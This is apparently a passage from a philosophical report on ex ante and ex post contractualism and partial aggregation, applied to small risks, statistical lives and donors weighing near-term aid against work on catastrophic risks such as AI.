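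Now suppose the risk of death is only one in 10,000 and ten million people face the headaches. Lazar thinks a person would have to accept this risk to prevent nine million expected headaches, so the person at risk of death no longer has a claim. The people facing headaches do have claims, because nobody has to suffer a headache to spare someone else such a small risk, so the agent should prevent the headaches.

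If this choice recurs 9,000 times with different people, there are 0.9 expected deaths on one side and 81 billion expected headaches on the other. The people at risk of death still have no claims, since each faces the same small risk. But the headache sufferers now lose their claims, because each would have a duty to bear a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths. With no claims on either side, the agent may maximize expected well-being, which means preventing the headaches if there are enough of them. The agent may therefore prevent the headaches both one choice at a time and across the whole series.

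The hybrid view also avoids the ex ante view's problem with statistical lives. In the choice between saving one known Californian and saving 800 unknown New Yorkers, the 800 expected deaths are relevant and outweigh the Californian's claim, so the agent should save the New Yorkers.

Lazar's article predates Horton's 2020 argument and doesn't address it, but the hybrid view would apparently reject the premise that the agent may not snap in the mass choice. Lazar writes that if preventing the headaches means that one unknown person in a billion will die, nobody has a claim and the agent may maximize expected well-being. Rejecting the premise leaves the series principles intact in the corridor, but it has the same drawback as the ex ante reply to Horton.

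To people who can't accept this, Lazar suggests combining an ex post view with a theory of dynamic choice on which a single act can be wrong even though the agent is permitted to create the same overall risk through a series of acts. They could then keep the verdict on the mass choice and reject the outcome principle instead, though Lazar considers this a long shot.

On the hybrid view, it also matters surprisingly much how many people share a danger. If one of ten people will die, each faces a 10% risk, and presumably none of them has a duty to bear it to prevent headaches, so the agent may not snap. If one of a billion people will die, the agent may snap, even though one person dies in both cases.

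The hybrid view also still needs a theory of choice over time. Suppose every ticket in the corridor goes to the same person. Each press adds only a one-in-a-billion risk, as in the single choice, but together the presses kill a known person to cure headaches, which the hybrid view forbids. The islands case also remains a problem. Under Lazar's rule for circular rankings, if claims favour A over B, B over C and C over A, the agent should treat the three options as tied and choose by overall well-being. This rule never applies on the islands, because the agent has only two options each day.

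## What the dispute means for catastrophic-risk priorities

Governments and donors sometimes have to choose between helping a few people with certainty and slightly reducing a danger to a great many. Francis gives the example of a government that can spend part of its budget on life-saving medical care or on preparing for an unlikely pandemic. If partial aggregation is correct, people's claims to protection from very small risks may not count in such choices, however many people share the danger.

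Curran uses this point against longtermism, the view that we often have compelling moral reason to focus on improving the prospects of people in the very far future. The case for longtermism depends heavily on the expected number of future people, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put at 100 trillion or more even on a very conservative calculation. With that many people, a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous expected benefit. Curran accepts the arithmetic but denies that it determines what we ought to do.

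### Ten patients or a hundred million people at risk

In Curran's central case, Arthur, a philanthropist, can either fund AI safety research or pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation to the research would halve that risk, to five in ten million. The research would save 0.0000005 × 100,000,000, or 50, lives in expectation, which is 40 more than the treatment.

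On the ex ante view, with the same scale and cut-off as before, each patient has a claim of 100 and each member of the public has a claim of 0.00005, which is too small to be relevant. The public's claims therefore don't count, even though they would sum to 5,000 against the patients' 1,000.

Curran's own argument uses a sacrifice test based on Voorhoeve's account of permissible self-concern, and doesn't need a numerical cut-off. A claim is relevant only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear that harm even when bearing it would spare somebody else the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, and nobody else can help. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but most people think he must cross. A claim against a tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when it competes with a claim against near-certain death. Curran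 acknowledges that people may judge more abstract cases differently, such as one where the rescuer must enter a low-risk death lottery, but gives more weight to everyday cases.

The verdict about Harry is plausible, but the test has much wider implications. In the lottery that kills 800 New Yorkers, each person's risk is so small that they would presumably have to accept it to save a choking child. Applied ex ante, the test would therefore dismiss all 800 deaths, which is the problem of statistical lives again. This gives a longtermist who wants to limit aggregation good reason to try the ex post view.

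Here the result depends on whether each person's risk is independent of the others'. If it is, about 100 people will die if Arthur treats the patients and about 50 if he funds the research. If we rank the possible deaths, as Steuwer suggests, the 75th is almost certain without the research and almost certain not to happen with it, so the claim against it has nearly full strength. Dozens of strong claims then compete with the patients' ten, and Arthur should fund the research.

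But the AI catastrophe would kill everyone or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 or 100 people die. For each of the 100 million possible victims, the research lowers the probability of death by five in ten million. Each claim therefore has a strength of 0.00005, as on the ex ante view, so Arthur should also treat the patients on the ex post view.

Curran defends this difference by asking what Arthur could say to the patients. If the risks are independent, he can tell them that helping them would have meant letting about 50 other people die. If the risk is all-or-nothing, he cannot say this, because he is almost certain that nobody would die as a result of his helping them. On Curran's view, expected numbers of deaths matter only to the extent that they reflect what we can reasonably expect to happen.

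### Objections to Curran's argument

One objection is that many of the dangers longtermists worry about are much more likely than one in a million. Curran replies that the claims are weak because the donation changes the risk so little, not because the initial risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the donation lowered it by the same five in ten million, each person's claim would still be 0.00005. Curran allows two exceptions. Some long-term actions, such as leaving money in trust, may be quite likely to work, and if future people can expect to be very badly off, their claims might deserve extra weight.

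This reply seems right about small donations. It is less clear that it applies to a large government programme, which might reduce a high risk by several percentage points.

Another objection is that an ex post theorist could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. The 100 million possible deaths would then be relevant to the patients' deaths, and their discounted sum would outweigh them. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we judge relevance first, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant next to a death, so we could never allow the flights, however small the risk.

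A reader of *Summary*, a forum post about an earlier version of Curran's paper, asks why the ex post view counts deaths that may never happen. The answer there is that the view has to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome, so it must count possible deaths, but discount them to avoid forbidding almost everything.

Curran concedes that the argument could count against anti-aggregative views instead. The argument seems to rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters as well as work for the far future, and some readers will take this as proof that such views are too insensitive to what is at stake. Curran still finds it plausible that morality forbids letting one person die to spare others a delay, and that it permits work on catastrophic risks. Curran suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently accept both claims.

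### The contractualist case for near-term aid

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, reaches a similar conclusion from ex ante contractualism. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bednets. The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualism favours preventing a few grave harms over preventing any number of tiny ones.
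2. On the ex ante view, large and tiny risks of the same harm compare in the same way. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, an agent who can't protect everyone should probably protect Amy, even though protecting the others would save two lives in expectation rather than half a life.
3. Giving to the global poor reduces some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction risks reduces anyone's.

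The third step is the most vulnerable. Donors usually don't know who will get a bednet, so each potential recipient gains only a small reduction in risk. Suppose a donation protects 1,000 of the million people who might receive nets, and each net lowers its owner's risk of death by one in 200. Before the distribution, each of the million gains a reduction of one in 200,000. That is only ten times the reduction in Arthur's case, whereas the benefit to each of his patients is two million times as large as that reduction. A tenfold gap might still make the smaller claims irrelevant, but a modest error in either estimate could close it.

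Rethink Priorities concedes that even contractualism would prioritize work on AI risk if the danger to people now alive were high enough and the work reduced it by enough, but doubts that most people hold views about AI that would support this. Its conclusion therefore depends on empirical estimates as well as on contractualism.

### Small risks that stay relevant

Francis defends the opposite verdict about a case much like Curran's. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. An agent can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Removing the risk would save 800 lives in expectation, but the standard ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans.

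The argument against them starts from the lottery that is sure to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. Francis thinks an agent should stop it rather than save one known person, so each New Yorker's claim must be relevant when compared with the claim of someone who will certainly die. If the lottery were changed so that either all the New Yorkers die or none do, each would still face a one-in-ten-thousand risk. The individualist restriction on claims implies that this change can't make their claims irrelevant.

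Francis's view conflicts with Curran's treatment of all-or-nothing risks. Curran thinks it matters that the agent can expect somebody to die in one case but not in the other, while Francis holds that each individual's position is the same in both. If claims belong to individuals, it is hard to see why one New Yorker's claim should weaken because everyone else would die in the same event.

Francis still has to explain why a tiny risk of death doesn't exclude trivial harms, since otherwise nobody could drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. The solution, called the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View, separates three things that "strength" can mean. Aggregative strength is how much a relevant claim adds to the total. Relevance-retaining strength is how well a claim resists being excluded. Irrelevance-making strength is its power to exclude other claims. On the scale used above, the numbers are:

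| Claim against | Aggregative strength | Relevance-retaining strength | Irrelevance-making strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One-in-ten-thousand risk of death | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Certain migraine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the relevance-retaining strength does not depend on probability, because it depends on how badly the person might be harmed. The Texans' claims set a cut-off of 25, which the New Yorkers' claims easily pass. These claims total 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, so the agent should protect New York. A migraine is irrelevant next to a certain death, but it counts next to one person's small risk of death, which sets a cut-off of only 0.0025.

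The same distinction resolves Curran's flight-path example. The islander's claim is relevant but too weak to exclude the passengers' claims, so the flights may go ahead if enough people benefit. In Arthur's case, the public's claims now count, and their total of 5,000 outweighs the patients' 1,000.

However, the view also permits snapping in the mass choice, because each person at risk has too weak a claim to exclude the headaches. Francis therefore avoids Horton's contradiction only by accepting a verdict that Horton considers inadequate.

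### Repeating Arthur's choice

Horton's form of argument can also be applied to Arthur's choice. The following illustration is this report's own and doesn't come from Horton or Curran.

Suppose an agent faces two million choices like Arthur's, each involving ten new patients and a different population of 100 million people. In each choice, the population receives one ticket in a two-million-ticket lottery if the agent treats the patients, and no ticket if the agent funds the research. One ticket is drawn after the last choice, and any population that holds it dies. We can ignore the risk that the research can't remove, because it is the same either way.

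If the agent treats the patients every time, 20 million patients live, and one catastrophe is certain to kill 100 million people. If the agent funds the research every time, the patients die and there is no catastrophe.

On the ex post view, as Curran applies it, the agent should treat the patients in each choice. By the series principles, the agent may then save 20 million patients rather than prevent a catastrophe that is certain to kill 100 million people. But in a single choice between those two outcomes, the ex post view would require the agent to prevent the catastrophe. This contradiction arises with lives at stake on both sides, not headaches or other trivial harms.

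The ex ante view avoids the contradiction. Even over the whole series, nobody's risk exceeds one in two million, so the view favours the patients throughout. It therefore favours saving 20 million people even though 100 million will foreseeably die as a result. Full aggregation favours the research in each choice, because 50 expected deaths outweigh 10, and over the whole series, because 100 million deaths outweigh 20 million. Francis's view also favours the research in both cases.

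Now suppose the same 100 million people are at risk in every choice. If the agent always treats the patients, these people end up with all two million tickets, and each person's total risk rises to certainty. The ex ante view still favours the patients in any one choice, because each choice adds only a one-in-two-million risk. But it forbids the series as a whole, so ex ante theorists have to reject one of the series principles too.

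Real catastrophes wouldn't depend on a single draw. With independent draws, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Expected deaths would be 100 million if the catastrophes threatened different populations and about 63 million if they threatened the same one, both far more than 20 million.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran defends disaster prevention on the grounds that, on the ex post view, a series of acts can be justified even though no single act in it is. For example, a volcano might have a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and the money to remove the danger could instead save one patient. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, so both views seem to favour the patient. But a programme of many such projects probably will save people, and the ex post view can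 then give those people's claims close to full strength.

Curran doubts that this would justify work on catastrophic risks, because the programme would need too many interventions. If the chances are independent, a 70% chance of saving at least one person would take about 2,400 volcano projects, but about 2.4 million donations like Arthur's. Curran also points out that precautions such as earthquake-resistant building reliably work when disaster strikes, so even a single project is likely to save lives eventually. We can't be as confident that an attempt to shape the far future would work, however long we wait.

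These points may explain why a donor today can treat volcanoes and AI differently, but the verdicts on the series remain awkward. With a single draw and a cut-off of a quarter, a programme of 499,999 choices creates a risk just under 25%, so the agent should treat all the patients. One more choice brings the risk to 25%, and the agent should fund the research every time. It is hard to believe that so much depends on what counts as one programme. Curran notes the related problem that a useless project could be justified simply by joining a programme that is already justified.

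### What would still need defending

If Horton is right, we can't dismiss work on catastrophic risks on the ground that each person's claim is too weak to count. But full aggregation doesn't settle every choice of this kind. Francis notes that some fully aggregative views give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. The Texans are much worse off in expectation than the New Yorkers, so such a view could still favour the Texans if the extra weight were large enough.

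Very small probabilities raise a further problem. If a quadrillion people will live in the future, lowering each one's risk of death by one in a trillion would save 1,000 lives in expectation. A full aggregationist who maximizes expected lives saved would have to choose this over saving the hundred Texans, and so would Francis. Curran counts ex post contractualism's resistance to arguments from tiny chances of enormous benefits as an advantage. A full aggregationist who wants to resist these arguments needs some other reason for giving tiny chances less weight.

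Even someone who maximizes expected lives saved needs good grounds for the estimated reduction in risk. On that view, Arthur should fund the research only if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million, which would save ten lives in expectation. The assumed reduction is five times that. Nobody can directly measure such a small change, so the estimate must rest on arguments about how likely the catastrophe is and how much the research would help. If those arguments overstate the reduction by more than a factor of five, Arthur should treat the patients instead.
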